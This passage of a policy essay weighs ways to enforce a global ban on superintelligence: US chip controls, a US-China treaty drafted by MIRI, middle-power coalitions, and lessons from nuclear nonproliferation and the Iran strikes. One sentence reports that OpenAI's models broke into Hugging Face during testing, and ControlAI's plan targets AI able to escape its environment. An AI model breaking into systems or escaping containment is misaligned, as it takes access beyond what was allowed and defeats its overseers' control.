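*Chips for Peace*, a proposal by Cullen O'Keefe, a lawyer at the Institute for Law & AI, came closer to a ban. Member countries would regulate advanced AI at home, share its benefits widely, and use export controls on chips and cloud computing to stop non-members from undercutting those commitments. O'Keefe still expected members to develop frontier AI, but the structure would suit a ban fairly well. Members would have to prohibit superintelligence rather than regulate it, and they would have fewer benefits to share because the ban would rule out the most valuable ones.

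These plans date from a time when Washington was tightening its controls and many people expected the United States to keep a long lead. Aschenbrenner went on to run an investment fund that bets on the growth of AI. O'Keefe's best-known later work is about designing AI agents that obey the law. Amodei's position has changed the most. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, he still thought it was untenable to stop or substantially slow AI because authoritarian countries would carry on, and that democracies could slow down only slightly, if they denied those countries chips. By the autumn he was one of the company heads calling for "pacing" instead of trying to win as fast as possible.

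### What pressure achieved against nuclear weapons

The United States has tried for eighty years to stop other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. The historian Francis Gavin, in *Strategies of Inhibition* (2015), argues that this was a central aim of its foreign policy, comparable to containing the Soviet Union. American governments used treaties, arms sales, promises of protection, sanctions, sabotage and threats of preventive war, and they used them on friends as well as enemies. Gavin thinks one motive was selfish, since a country with nuclear weapons is harder for the United States to push around.

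Nuclear weapons have spread less than many people expected. In 1963 President Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them by the 1970s, but nine have them today. In 1976 South Korea gave up a plan to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium after the United States threatened to withdraw support. Taiwan shut down its nuclear weapons programme under American pressure in 1988, after a senior scientist defected with the details.

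Both depended on the United States for their defence. Nicholas Miller, a political scientist, found a similar pattern in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014). The threat of sanctions deterred countries that relied on American trade and aid, often before they started a nuclear weapons programme. The sanctions Washington imposed usually failed, because the countries that had gone ahead were mostly those that could withstand them or had not expected them.

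America's failures to stop other countries from building nuclear weapons matter more for a ban. The Soviet Union, China, India, Pakistan and North Korea all built them against American wishes. Washington cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its nuclear programme, then resumed the aid two years later because it needed Pakistani help against the Soviet army in Afghanistan. Kennedy's and Johnson's advisers studied an attack on China's nuclear sites. Johnson's advisers decided against it shortly before China's first test in October 1964, even though China could not yet retaliate with nuclear weapons.

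The record on stopping the spread of nuclear weapons is quite good despite nine failures or exceptions, because the world has survived nine nuclear powers. A single failure could defeat a ban on superintelligence. The United States also offered its allies a substitute for having their own nuclear weapons, a promise to defend them with its arsenal. It could not offer to protect them with superintelligence unless it broke the ban itself, and then few governments would consider it a ban.

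### Bombing Iran's nuclear programme

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June with its heaviest conventional bombs. The attacks hit Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, and destroyed or badly damaged the enrichment plants that foreign governments knew were operating, according to *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran’s nuclear program, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report carried by Arab News. Arms Control Association's *Did Iran's Nuclear and Missile Programs Pose an Imminent Threat?* (2026) places the operating plants at Natanz and Fordow. Iran had also declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan, but inspectors had never seen it. Trump said the strikes had obliterated the programme.

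The attack seems to have delayed an Iranian bomb by about six months. According to Reuters' sources, American intelligence agencies estimated before the attack that Iran could build a bomb in three to six months, and afterward that it would need nine months to a year. CSIS's *Disentangling the Five Key Questions on Iran’s Nuclear Program* reports that two independent experts, James Acton of the Carnegie Endowment and Jeffrey Lewis of the Middlebury Institute, similarly judged that Iran could still build a weapon within a year.

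The Institute for Science and International Security, run by the former UN inspector David Albright, is more optimistic. It assessed the damage in May 2026, after a second and much larger campaign that had also hit weapons-development sites and killed scientists. It found that Iran would have a low chance of completing a working bomb even in one to two years, according to *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026). Part of the disagreement is about whether to count only uranium and centrifuges, which set a minimum time, or also the loss of skilled people, which makes it more likely that a bomb would fail. American intelligence agencies left their estimate unchanged after two months of the second war, although Reuters noted that some assessments differed.

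Nobody can settle the argument, because the attack also ended most inspections. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had visited Iranian sites almost daily, but Iran has not let them return to the bombed ones. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the inspectors could not account for 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Much of it is probably in tunnels at Isfahan that America's most powerful bombs can't reach. The IAEA does not know where the Isfahan enrichment plant is. Its inspectors were due to visit the plant on the day the bombing began, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026).

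The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, two days after a round of talks that the Omani mediator had called productive. The Arms Control Association says there was no evidence at the time that Iran was working towards an imminent weapon. Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. A truce followed in April. In June the two sides agreed a memorandum under which Iran would at minimum dilute its enriched uranium and the United States would waive sanctions (AP, *US officials say Iran deal calls for diluting uranium at minimum*, 2026). The agreement soon collapsed over the strait. By December the US navy was blockading Iranian ports (The Times of Israel, *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock*, 2026), and Trump said he no longer wanted a deal.

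The war also did political damage at home. After the Republicans lost the November elections, Vice President JD Vance wrote that "The reason we lost is the war", according to Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026). A president considering bombing a foreign data centre would take that into account.

The comparison with AI is imperfect but partly useful. A large data centre is like an enrichment plant in that it is big, fixed and expensive to replace, so bombing it during a training run might set the violator back many months. The weights of a finished model are more like the missing uranium, except that the owner can copy them and move them over a network. An enforcer would therefore have to strike before the training finished, on the evidence it had at the time, and could expect to lose its inspectors afterwards. Iran now argues that it need not accept full monitoring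 while the United States threatens to attack it. A government that expected the United States to use inspectors' findings to choose bombing targets could make the same argument about its data centres.

### Everyone except China

The United States acting alone would move faster than any other candidate. The Bureau of Industry and Security released its November rule before taking public comments and expected it to take effect three days later. Drafting a treaty with the same reach could take years. The United States would also settle disputes over red lines, fairly or not, because only its reading of the evidence would count.

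The United States could probably stop most countries this way. Brazil, Malaysia or the Gulf states could not train a very large model without foreign chips, and they would lose a great deal from import restrictions or being cut off from the dollar system. Many would probably not try, judging by the history of nuclear proliferation. These countries would depend less on American chips if China began exporting large numbers of its own, which the American guidance on Huawei was partly meant to prevent.

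China is the hard case, and the most important one because its companies are the closest rivals to the American ones. Unlike Iran, China has nuclear weapons (the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated about 600 warheads in 2025), so bombing a Chinese data centre would risk a nuclear war. Sabotage would probably slow a Chinese project rather than end it, for the reasons Abecassis gives in his criticism of MAIM.

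The remaining option, chip controls, would also only delay superintelligence, because better algorithms would make up for even a tenfold shortage of computing power in about two years. The delay could be valuable if someone used it to negotiate.

China would also have little reason to trust the ban. It would see the country with the most advanced AI companies restricting everyone else's chips while promising, without foreign inspectors, to restrain itself. Even American allies could reasonably doubt that the United States would obey its own rule. Mao Ning, a spokeswoman for the Chinese foreign ministry, responded to the San Francisco Declaration by opposing "closed, exclusive groupings", in VOA's paraphrase. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) reports that the Chinese commerce ministry promised countermeasures against the November chip rule. Even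 the cautious government in the payoff example would race if it expected its rival to build, and Beijing could decide to race too if the United States coerced others without accepting inspection itself. The obvious remedy would be to let Chinese inspectors into American data centres, but then the United States would no longer be enforcing the ban alone.

American policy also changes too often. The Biden administration published a worldwide licensing system for AI chips in January 2025. Trump's officials announced in May, before companies had to comply, that they would not enforce it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025). They approved H200 sales to China that December, then restricted Chinese access to chips in other countries eleven months later. The United States also signed a nuclear agreement with Iran and other powers in 2015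 and left it in 2018. By 2021, Iran was enriching uranium to 60%.

A law passed by Congress would be harder to reverse than a BIS rule. But the Sanders and Casar bill has not come close to passing, and even if it passed, a later Congress could repeal it. A president who opposed the ban could also stop enforcing it abroad, as Trump's officials did with the Biden chip rule.

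## Could the United States and China enforce it together?

Scher and colleagues start from that remedy in their draft treaty, under which the United States and China would each have inspectors working in the other's data centres and would police everyone else together. The treaty has fifteen articles with a commentary on each, and is the most detailed plan for enforcing a ban.

The MIRI team calls the treaty's members a coalition and wants as many states as possible to join. But until the two founders admit others to the governing Executive Council, every other state would have duties but no vote, so the draft counts as a condominium.

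### A council of two

Article III creates an Executive Council to set policy, adopt the budget and approve surprise inspections. It also creates a Coalition Technical Body, under the Council, to track chips, check what data centres are running and decide which research to ban. The Council would appoint the body's Director-General for a four-year term, renewable once, and could recall that person early.

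Every "proactive" decision of the Council needs the consent of all its members, and each member can also veto the technical body's decisions. If the United States and China were the only members, either could block almost anything. They would also pay for the regular budget, in shares they agreed between themselves. Scher and colleagues compare the Council to the IAEA's Board of Governors, but that board has 35 members and decides most questions by majority. In 2006 it voted 27 to 3 to report Iran to the Security Council.

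The drafters kept the Council small partly because a body with few members can change its rules quickly when the technology changes. They expect the influence of the United States and China to bring in nearly every other country. The Council could invite other governments to its debates, and might later give seats to states with great power or special leverage over AI. But each new seat would add another veto. If every member independently objected to one proposal in ten, a council of two would pass 81% of proposals and a council of five only 59%.

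Suppose a Brazilian university wanted to train a model with 10²³ FLOP, between the monitoring threshold of 10²² and the prohibition at 10²⁴. It would have to show the technical body its code, its training data and an estimate of the computing required, and it could use only methods on an approved list. An American and a Chinese inspector at the site would then both have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse or demand changes. If the Brazilian government thought a refusal was unfair, it could complain to the Council, where the American and Chinese governments would decide.

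The two powers would also control the trade in chipmaking machines, because any sale between members would need the Council's consent. ASML would need Beijing's permission to ship a machine to Japan or the United States. Washington already has considerable influence over what ASML sells to China, so the new power would go mainly to Beijing.

Under Article XIV the Council could amend the treaty for every party. Its amendments would take effect as soon as the Council's own members agreed. Other parties could suggest amendments, but the Council would not have to adopt them. The commentary describes major revisions as needing "substantial support from the parties", but the article contains no such requirement. By comparison, an amendment to the UN Charter binds every member only after two-thirds of them have ratified it, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. A government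 that disliked an amendment could only leave the treaty, which would require giving up its large chip clusters.

### When the two disagree

| Decision | What the draft requires | If one of the two refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a run between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Written approval from both countries' inspectors | The run does not start |
| Selling chipmaking machines to another member | Consent of the whole Council | The sale does not happen |
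| Exempting a safe project from the limits | Approval by the technical body, subject to veto | The project gets no exemption |
| Keeping an emergency cut in the limits for more than 30 days | Approval by the Council | The old limit returns |
| Inspecting a suspected site | Consent of the whole Council | Nobody inspects it |
| Penalising a member for a breach | Consent of the whole Council | The Council does nothing |

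A refusal makes the ban stricter when the two governments are deciding whether to permit something, such as a training run or a sale. It makes the ban weaker when they are deciding whether to act against someone. (Article XI does not state the vote needed to find a breach, but the general rule on consensus would seem to cover it.)

Needing both governments' consent is a particular problem in emergencies. The MIRI team calls its thresholds best guesses and expects to revise them, so the Director-General can tighten them immediately if waiting would be dangerous. Suppose someone invented a training method seven times as efficient as the existing ones, as the transformer was. To keep new models at the same level of ability, the Director-General would have to cut the ceiling on training from 10²⁴ FLOP to about 1.4 × 10²³. If either government objected to keeping the cut beyond 30 days, the ceiling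 would go back up, and developers could use the new method with seven times as much computing as the technical body thought safe. The drafters could have made emergency cuts last until both governments agreed to lift them, but neither government would readily give an official that much power over its own companies.

Either country could also refuse for reasons unrelated to AI. Under the draft, companies in each country would need signatures from the other's inspectors, and either government could easily withhold them in the next trade dispute.

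### When one of them is the suspect

Suppose American intelligence suspects that China is hiding an AI project in a warehouse. Under Article XI, Washington would raise its concern with Beijing, which would have five days to explain. If Washington wasn't satisfied, it could ask the Council for a challenge inspection, a short-notice visit to a suspected site. China would be one of the two governments voting on the request, and the draft doesn't bar a suspected government from voting. If China consented, it would have to open the site within 24 hours, but the inspectors would need its approval. The draft allows at most 20 such inspections a year in any one country.

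Scher and colleagues modelled these inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, the 1993 treaty that bans chemical weapons, but reversed its voting rule. Under the convention, when one member requests a "challenge inspection" of another, it goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council votes to stop it. Neither the accuser nor the accused takes part in that vote. Excluding the accused would not work on a council of two, because the accuser would then decide alone. They could instead have let the Director-General order an inspection unless both governments objected. Even with a good rule, governments might not use it. No member of the convention requested a challenge inspection in its first 25 years.

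The suspect's veto is a limited obstacle because it does not cover declared data centres, which inspectors would monitor continuously. Each power would also run its own verification programme through its intelligence agencies, and the technical body would have to give both programmes everything it learned, unfiltered. Each government would also promise not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide things from them. These measures partly answer Abecassis's objection to MAIM, that a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a breach it can't see.

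The veto protects undeclared sites and weakens the case for trusting lightly monitored ones. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably find data centres with around 10,000 H100s, but are unsure whether they could find ones with 1,000. A hidden cluster of 1,000 could complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 12 days. One such run would probably not produce a superintelligence, but a government willing to hide one run could hide several. The draft also allows less intrusive checks at sensitive facilities, such as military data centres, which are an obvious place for a secret government project.

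Refusing an inspection would be evidence of guilt. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 10% chance that the warehouse holds an illegal cluster. Suppose also that China would refuse an inspection 90% of the time if it were guilty and 20% of the time if it were innocent, perhaps because the building contained an unrelated military secret. After a refusal, the chance of guilt would be 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.18), or one in three. That is too high for the United States to ignore, but China would still probably be innocent.

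Washington could then impose sanctions or, in the extreme case, take protective action without the Council's approval, and Beijing could do the same if the suspect were American. So the treaty would have no enforcer above the two powers. They would deter each other much as they would under MAIM, but with better information and agreed limits that are easier to recognise. The treaty would work more like a shared police force when the suspect was a third country, such as Brazil or France.

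### Taiwan

TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips, according to the estimate Scher and colleagues use. Inspectors would therefore have to work in Taiwan, which Beijing considers part of China and would not accept as a separate member of the treaty.

The MIRI team borrows a solution from nuclear inspections. Taiwan has declared that it considers itself bound by the principles of the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), the 1968 agreement that limits the spread of nuclear weapons. IAEA inspectors visit its nuclear facilities under an agreement between Taiwan, the United States and the agency. Taiwan could similarly declare itself bound by the ban and admit inspectors. (The commentary describes Taiwan as never having signed the NPT. In fact, the government in Taipei signed it in 1968, when it still held China's seat at the United Nations.)

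The comparison has limits. Beijing has every reason to welcome inspectors who keep Taiwan from building a bomb, but it wants Taiwan's chipmaking technology, which Washington wants to keep out of China's hands. The technical body would monitor chip production from fabrication onwards and would have to share its findings with both governments. Taiwan would be exposing its most valuable industry to a government that has never ruled out taking the island by force, and it would have no vote on how far the monitoring went.

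The Council could also cap the number of AI chips the world makes each year. Many people in Taiwan believe that the world's dependence on TSMC helps deter a Chinese attack, and a cap would reduce that dependence. A cap might also reduce Beijing's interest in the factories, but Taiwan's government would take a large risk by relying on that. A blockade of the island would threaten the treaty too, because it would cut inspectors off from the world's most important chip factories just when the two powers running the inspections were close to war.

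### How two rivals policed nuclear weapons

Hedley Bull, an Australian theorist of international relations, described in *The Anarchical Society* (1977) how great powers can keep order without a world government. They avoid crises and limit wars among themselves, and use their superior strength to direct other states. Each may dominate its own region, they may agree to respect each other's spheres of influence, or they may act together in a concert or condominium. Bull thought this special role depended on other states accepting it to some degree. He also thought great powers could seldom spell out their privileges, because states are supposed to be equals, but the MIRI draft does spell them out.

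The closest precedent is the joint American and Soviet effort to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. The usual account of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is that states without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them, in return for civilian nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would work towards disarmament. In *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime* (2015), Coe and Vaynman argue that the treaty was less a bargain than an arrangement the superpowers imposed on everyone else. Both superpowers stood to lose if nuclear weapons spread, and both had weaker allies they could pressure.

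There is good evidence that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. They jointly chaired the Geneva committee that negotiated the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in August 1967 they submitted identical drafts. By then Washington had dropped plans for a shared NATO nuclear force that would have included West Germany, a force Moscow strongly opposed. In August 1977 the Soviet Union told the United States that South Africa seemed to be preparing a nuclear test in the Kalahari Desert. American intelligence confirmed the preparations, several governments put pressure on South Africa, and no test took place.

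But South Africa then built six nuclear bombs in secret. The United States also tolerated Israel's nuclear weapons and, for much of the 1980s, Pakistan's programme. American pressure alone may explain why allies such as South Korea gave up their plans for nuclear weapons. So it is hard to say how much of the NPT's success came from collusion between the superpowers and how much from each restraining its own allies.

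The superpowers also failed to act together against China, the strongest of the states trying to acquire nuclear weapons. In 1963 an American envoy tried to interest the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev in acting against China's programme, and Khrushchev declined. In 1969 a Soviet diplomat asked how Washington would react to an attack on Chinese nuclear sites, and the Americans discouraged it. China denounced the NPT as a superpower scheme to keep a monopoly and did not join until 1992.

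The biggest difference is that the NPT let the superpowers keep their own weapons, while the ban would also apply to the countries enforcing it. The superpowers' combined arsenals grew from under 40,000 warheads when they signed the treaty to more than 60,000 in the mid-1980s. So the nuclear collusion is fairly good evidence that two rivals can agree to restrain third countries, but much weaker evidence that they would restrain themselves.

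Other Cold War treaties are more encouraging on that point. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors watch the gates of selected missile factories. The treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of breaking it. The MIRI draft would require the United States and China to accept this kind of mutual inspection while jointly policing other states. The two countries have never signed a bilateral nuclear arms treaty, so they would start with less experience than the United States and the Soviet Union had in 1987.

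### Talks in 2026

Scher and colleagues don't expect the two governments to sign their treaty soon, and they sketch steps toward it. First, the two leaders would make a joint declaration that included a promise not to be first to use AI-driven cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. The governments would then set up secure channels between officials, notify each other of large training runs, and exchange confidential information about their most dangerous systems every year. They would negotiate limits and test ways to verify them only after taking these steps.

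In 2026 the two governments began to talk about one of these steps, a channel for reporting AI incidents. When Trump visited Beijing in May, they discussed an official AI dialogue but did not formally set one up. On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng, in New York and proposed that each side alert the other to AI incidents that could threaten national security. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the Americans kept export controls on chips out of the proposal.

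Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington a few days later, but the summit ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). The White House then announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Bessent said in a speech on 10 November that the dialogue would also cover ways of testing advanced models before their release. He warned that the two countries should have "no illusions" about their differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

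The incident channel was still not working by mid-November. Officials relied mainly on direct contact between senior figures, according to Reuters sources cited in VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). Even a working channel would help only if both sides answered it. In February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

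The two governments may also know too little about their own laboratories to report on them. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous abilities. The main federal agency that tests AI has a budget of $15 million a year, compared with almost $90 million for its British counterpart. China's government has much more authority over its companies, but it divides the supervision of AI among several agencies. A government that doesn't know what its own laboratories are doing could not vouch for them to a rival, and inspecting another country's laboratories would be even harder.

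Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. VOA noted that no written statement from the meeting included this. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports that Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, quoted Xi in more general terms, as wanting the two countries to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. The two accounts are compatible, but only Bessent's describes an agreement about weapons. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi had publicly affirmed a narrower principle, that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

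None of these talks concerned a ban. In Shenzhen Trump called the technology "almost completely good", and he has said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation". The day after the summit he said the two countries could establish safeguards together, but also that "Whoever wins SI wins". According to *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026), from the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times, he also meant to keep limits on chip exports to China. In the payoff example, a government that sees a large prize and a small risk would talk this way, and Chinese promises alone would not stop such a government.

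### China's stated position

China set out its view in the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, which states that every country, whatever its size or political system, has an equal right to develop and use AI. The initiative opposes exclusive groups and the use of technological monopolies to hold other countries back, and it supports discussing a new international body within the United Nations. The Global AI Governance Action Plan of July 2025 also gives the UN a central role. Both documents call for AI to be safe, but neither proposes a ban on superintelligence.

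A council of two is hard to reconcile with these principles. China has promised to defend countries' equal right to develop AI, but it would be helping to deny that right to others, including the members of the AI organisation it founded in July 2026. It has also long been wary of appearing to run the world with Washington. In 2009 its premier, Wen Jiabao, told President Obama that China did not agree with the idea of a "G2". Trump likes the term and used it for his meeting with Xi in October 2025.

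Beijing has accepted privileges before, though, and its objection to unequal treaties was strongest when it was outside them. It uses its veto in the Security Council, and it belongs to the NPT as one of the five states the treaty allows to have nuclear weapons.

The draft might also remove one of China's main complaints. Beijing has objected to measures that would restrict its ability to catch up with the United States, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. The draft would apply the same limits to both countries, and they are low enough to stop the leading American developers too. Scher and colleagues admit that their plan "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI". That could make it easier to accept in Beijing than in Washington. Even Dario Amodei, who wants to slow AI development, has written that a Chinese lead would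 be a grave danger. China would still have to give up its plans to overtake the United States and allow American inspectors to enter its data centres and interview its researchers.

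## Could a treaty coalition enforce it without the great powers in charge?

Neither Washington nor Beijing seems close to signing such a treaty, so some campaigners would begin with other countries. In his RUSI commentary, Browne argues that a technology nobody can control would deprive every state of its sovereignty, so all governments should in principle be able to agree to prohibit it. In *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, the Labour peer Lord Hunt also calls for Britain to lead. He recalls that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, said at Davos in January 2026 that he would support a pause if other companies and countries did the same. A coalition might help assure people in Hassabis's position that others would pause too.

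Most of these plans rely on "middle powers", countries such as Japan, Germany and Brazil that have large economies but cannot match the United States or China in advanced AI. Scholars disagree about the definition, according to *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026). Coalition members would first bind themselves to the ban, then trade freely with each other and restrict trade with everyone else. Each new member would make staying outside more costly, so a coalition of a few states could in theory attract the rest.

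### How the proposed coalitions would work

Miotti's (2023) draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, sets the lowest bar for starting a coalition because it would take effect 60 days after a second state ratified it. Members would ban AI systems trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, regulate those above 10²¹, and report where they keep large concentrations of chips. The ban covers making, owning and using such systems, so members would have to give up DeepSeek-R1 and most leading models, which the MIRI draft would let them keep.

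Members would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the cap, though the draft has no voting rule. They would promise to negotiate an agency that could adjust the cap and eventually lift it. A member that suspected someone of building a dangerous system would report it to the Security Council, and any member could leave with six months' notice. A few small countries could bring this treaty into force quite quickly, but countries that stayed out would lose nothing, and the treaty would not put any pressure on an American or Chinese company.

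ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) asks more of its members and aims to hold off superintelligence for at least 20 years. Each country would first pass its own laws banning AI systems that improve other AI systems or can escape their environments, and requiring licences for large models. (An early reader objected that the rule against AI improving AI would cover nearly every useful system, including ChatGPT.) National regulators would decide who had broken the rules, and could stop a training run, prosecute the people responsible or dissolve a company. Countries would then set up international institutions to keep rivalry between states from undermining the arrangement, along with a joint research project called GUARD.

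Countries outside the treaty would presumably not get GUARD's results, but most of the pressure in this plan falls on companies and would do little to deter a government that backed its own developers. ControlAI also wants regulators to be independent of politics, which would be hard to arrange in China, where the Communist Party supervises them.

The London AI company Conjecture and ControlAI published a much more forceful plan in 2025, *How middle powers may prevent the development of artificial superintelligence*. They argue that middle powers can neither win a race to superintelligence nor talk the superpowers out of one. Many may therefore side with a superpower and hope that it respects their independence after it wins, which the two organisations call the "Vassal's Wager". The organisations would prefer that middle powers join forces to deter everyone, including the superpowers, from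 developing superintelligence.

Members would accept monitoring like that in the MIRI draft. They would also stop exporting AI hardware and software to non-members, and restrict imports of AI services from them. If an outsider continued dangerous research, the members would impose targeted sanctions, then broad embargoes, then complete economic isolation. In the extreme case, they would treat the research as equivalent to an armed attack and claim a right of self-defence. They would agree in advance which breach triggers which penalty, so that they act together and no single country faces all the retaliation. Someone would still have to judge whether an outsider's actions triggered a penalty, usually without inspectors in its data centres.

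The agreement would take effect only when its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Below that size, members would bear the economic cost of cutting off trade without gaining much leverage, and would antagonise the superpowers too early. The population condition is harder to meet. On 2024 figures, the EU, Britain, Japan, South Korea, Canada and Australia together have about 30% of world GDP but only about 9% of its people. Adding India, which has almost 18%, would be enough. Without India, the coalition would need something like Indonesia, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan.

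By September 2026 Miotti's plan again included the United States, and it started with bilateral deals rather than one treaty. He rejects a global regulator, so each government would police its own companies and the strongest governments would deal with outsiders. He does not set out how penalties would escalate.

*AGI governance through multi-sovereign deterrence*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the leading role to European states. They would form an open coalition early and tell other countries roughly what would provoke a response, while keeping the exact thresholds ambiguous. Conjecture and ControlAI want precise thresholds so that outsiders know which lines not to cross. Precise thresholds also make it easier for 30 or 40 governments to act at the same time, which is difficult even when they agree on what has happened.

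### What the middle powers could withhold

Middle powers have considerable leverage over the production of AI chips. ASML's machines and TSMC's factories are the best-known sources of this leverage, but the chips also need special memory and light-sensitive chemicals that come mostly from South Korea and Japan.

| | What it supplies | What makes it vulnerable |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | All the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits | ASML builds key parts in the United States, and made about 36% of its 2024 sales in China |
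| Japan | Roughly 90% of the photoresist, the light-sensitive coating on silicon wafers | About 55,000 American troops help defend it |
| South Korea | About 80% of high-bandwidth memory in 2025 | About 28,500 American troops help defend it |
| Taiwan | Around 90% of the most advanced processors for AI chips | It relies on American arms, and TSMC made about 70% of its 2024 revenue in North America |

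A complete cut-off of new chips would hurt American AI companies badly. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the computing used in the largest training runs has grown by a factor of four to five a year. Better algorithms add a factor of about three, so effective computing grows by a factor of 12 to 15 a year. Without new chips, developers would soon have to rely on better algorithms alone. That would slow them considerably, but it would not enforce the ban, because they could keep training on the chips they already have. In 2024 xAI was already running a cluster of 100,000 H100s, which could finish a run of 10²⁴ FLOP in hours.

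The cut-off would also hurt the countries that imposed it. The policy analyst Anton Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have leverage but calls using it "economically suicidal". He says the 2025 plan has no way to back out and that any member that defected would gain a lot. The plan's supporters would spread the harm from retaliation across the coalition, but Washington could still approach members one at a time. The coalition could heavily penalize leaving, but that would also discourage governments from joining.

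Recent experience supports Leicht. When Trump threatened steep tariffs in 2025, Japan, the EU and South Korea each made a separate deal with him in the last ten days of July. The EU then suspended the retaliation it had prepared against €93 billion of American goods. Exports make up more than 40% of South Korea's economy and only about 11% of America's, so a trade war would hurt South Korea far more. China did better that autumn by using rare earths as leverage, and the United States suspended its rule on affiliates of blacklisted companies. But China is a single government and had prepared for the fight.

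### Conditions on market access, and the call for an agency

PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a milder use of middle-power leverage, which Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr proposed in October 2026. Countries such as India, Japan, South Korea, Brazil, South Africa and the members of the EU would make access to their combined markets conditional on independent audits and testing before release. Together they have about 29% of world GDP and about the same share of the world's population. LaForge and Orr also want them to share testing facilities, report incidents to each other and agree on red lines before the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.

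American technology companies earn about half their revenue abroad. In 2024 Alphabet, Google's parent, made 51% of its revenue outside the United States, including 29% in Europe, the Middle East and Africa. Microsoft made 49% abroad in the year to June 2025. Most of that money came from advertising and ordinary software, so these figures show how much revenue foreign governments could threaten but give little indication of how much comes from AI. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that nearly 80% of consumer use of its Claude models came from outside the United States, but its revenue could be distributed quite differently. Chinese developers have less to lose because they sell mostly at home and give many of their models away.

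The EU already sets conditions for access to its market. Under its AI Act, developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP must assess and reduce the risks those models pose or face fines of up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. Leicht doubts that the EU could enforce rules that seriously burdened an American developer, because the company would ask the US government for help. The fine is also small compared with what a company would expect to earn from superintelligence.

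Even a strictly enforced EU rule might apply too late. Tests before release do not stop a company from training a superintelligence in Texas, using it internally and never selling it in Europe. OpenAI's models were still in testing when they broke into Hugging Face. Anthony Aguirre heads the Future of Life Institute, which published the Statement on Superintelligence. His broader demand in *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026) avoids some of this problem. He wants every country to require a licence before development begins, halt work on AI that improves itself, and shut companies out of its market if they can't meet basic safety requirements. To enforce a ban, the condition for market access would have to cover every model a company trains anywhere in the world, whether or not the company sells it.

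The idea of an international agency has wider support. LaForge and Orr say more than 30 political leaders have endorsed a call for closer coordination and an international AI agency. On 21 September 2026, 22 countries led by Finland and Norway adopted a declaration in New York with a similar aim. According to DCNews' *22 de state susțin apelul pentru menținerea inteligenței artificiale „sub control uman”*, a Romanian account of Politico's reporting, the text requires AI to remain under human guidance, supervision and control. The signatories call on companies to test models before release and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to analyse the risks. They also propose common standards, mutual reporting of serious incidents, and an international institution based on existing monitoring systems.

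The declaration does not call for a halt or even a slowdown, so its signatories have not endorsed a ban. President Alexander Stubb of Finland would like an agency similar to the IAEA within the UN, but is willing to put it elsewhere so that Trump does not reject it as a UN body. Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, hopes the G7 and the British presidency of the G20 will take up the idea, and Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, backs it. Britain, France, Italy and Poland had not signed, and neither had the United States or China. A day later Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI. Such an agency would be useful to a coalition that later agreed on a ban, because it would already have inspectors and a budget.

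### Trade limits and the ozone layer

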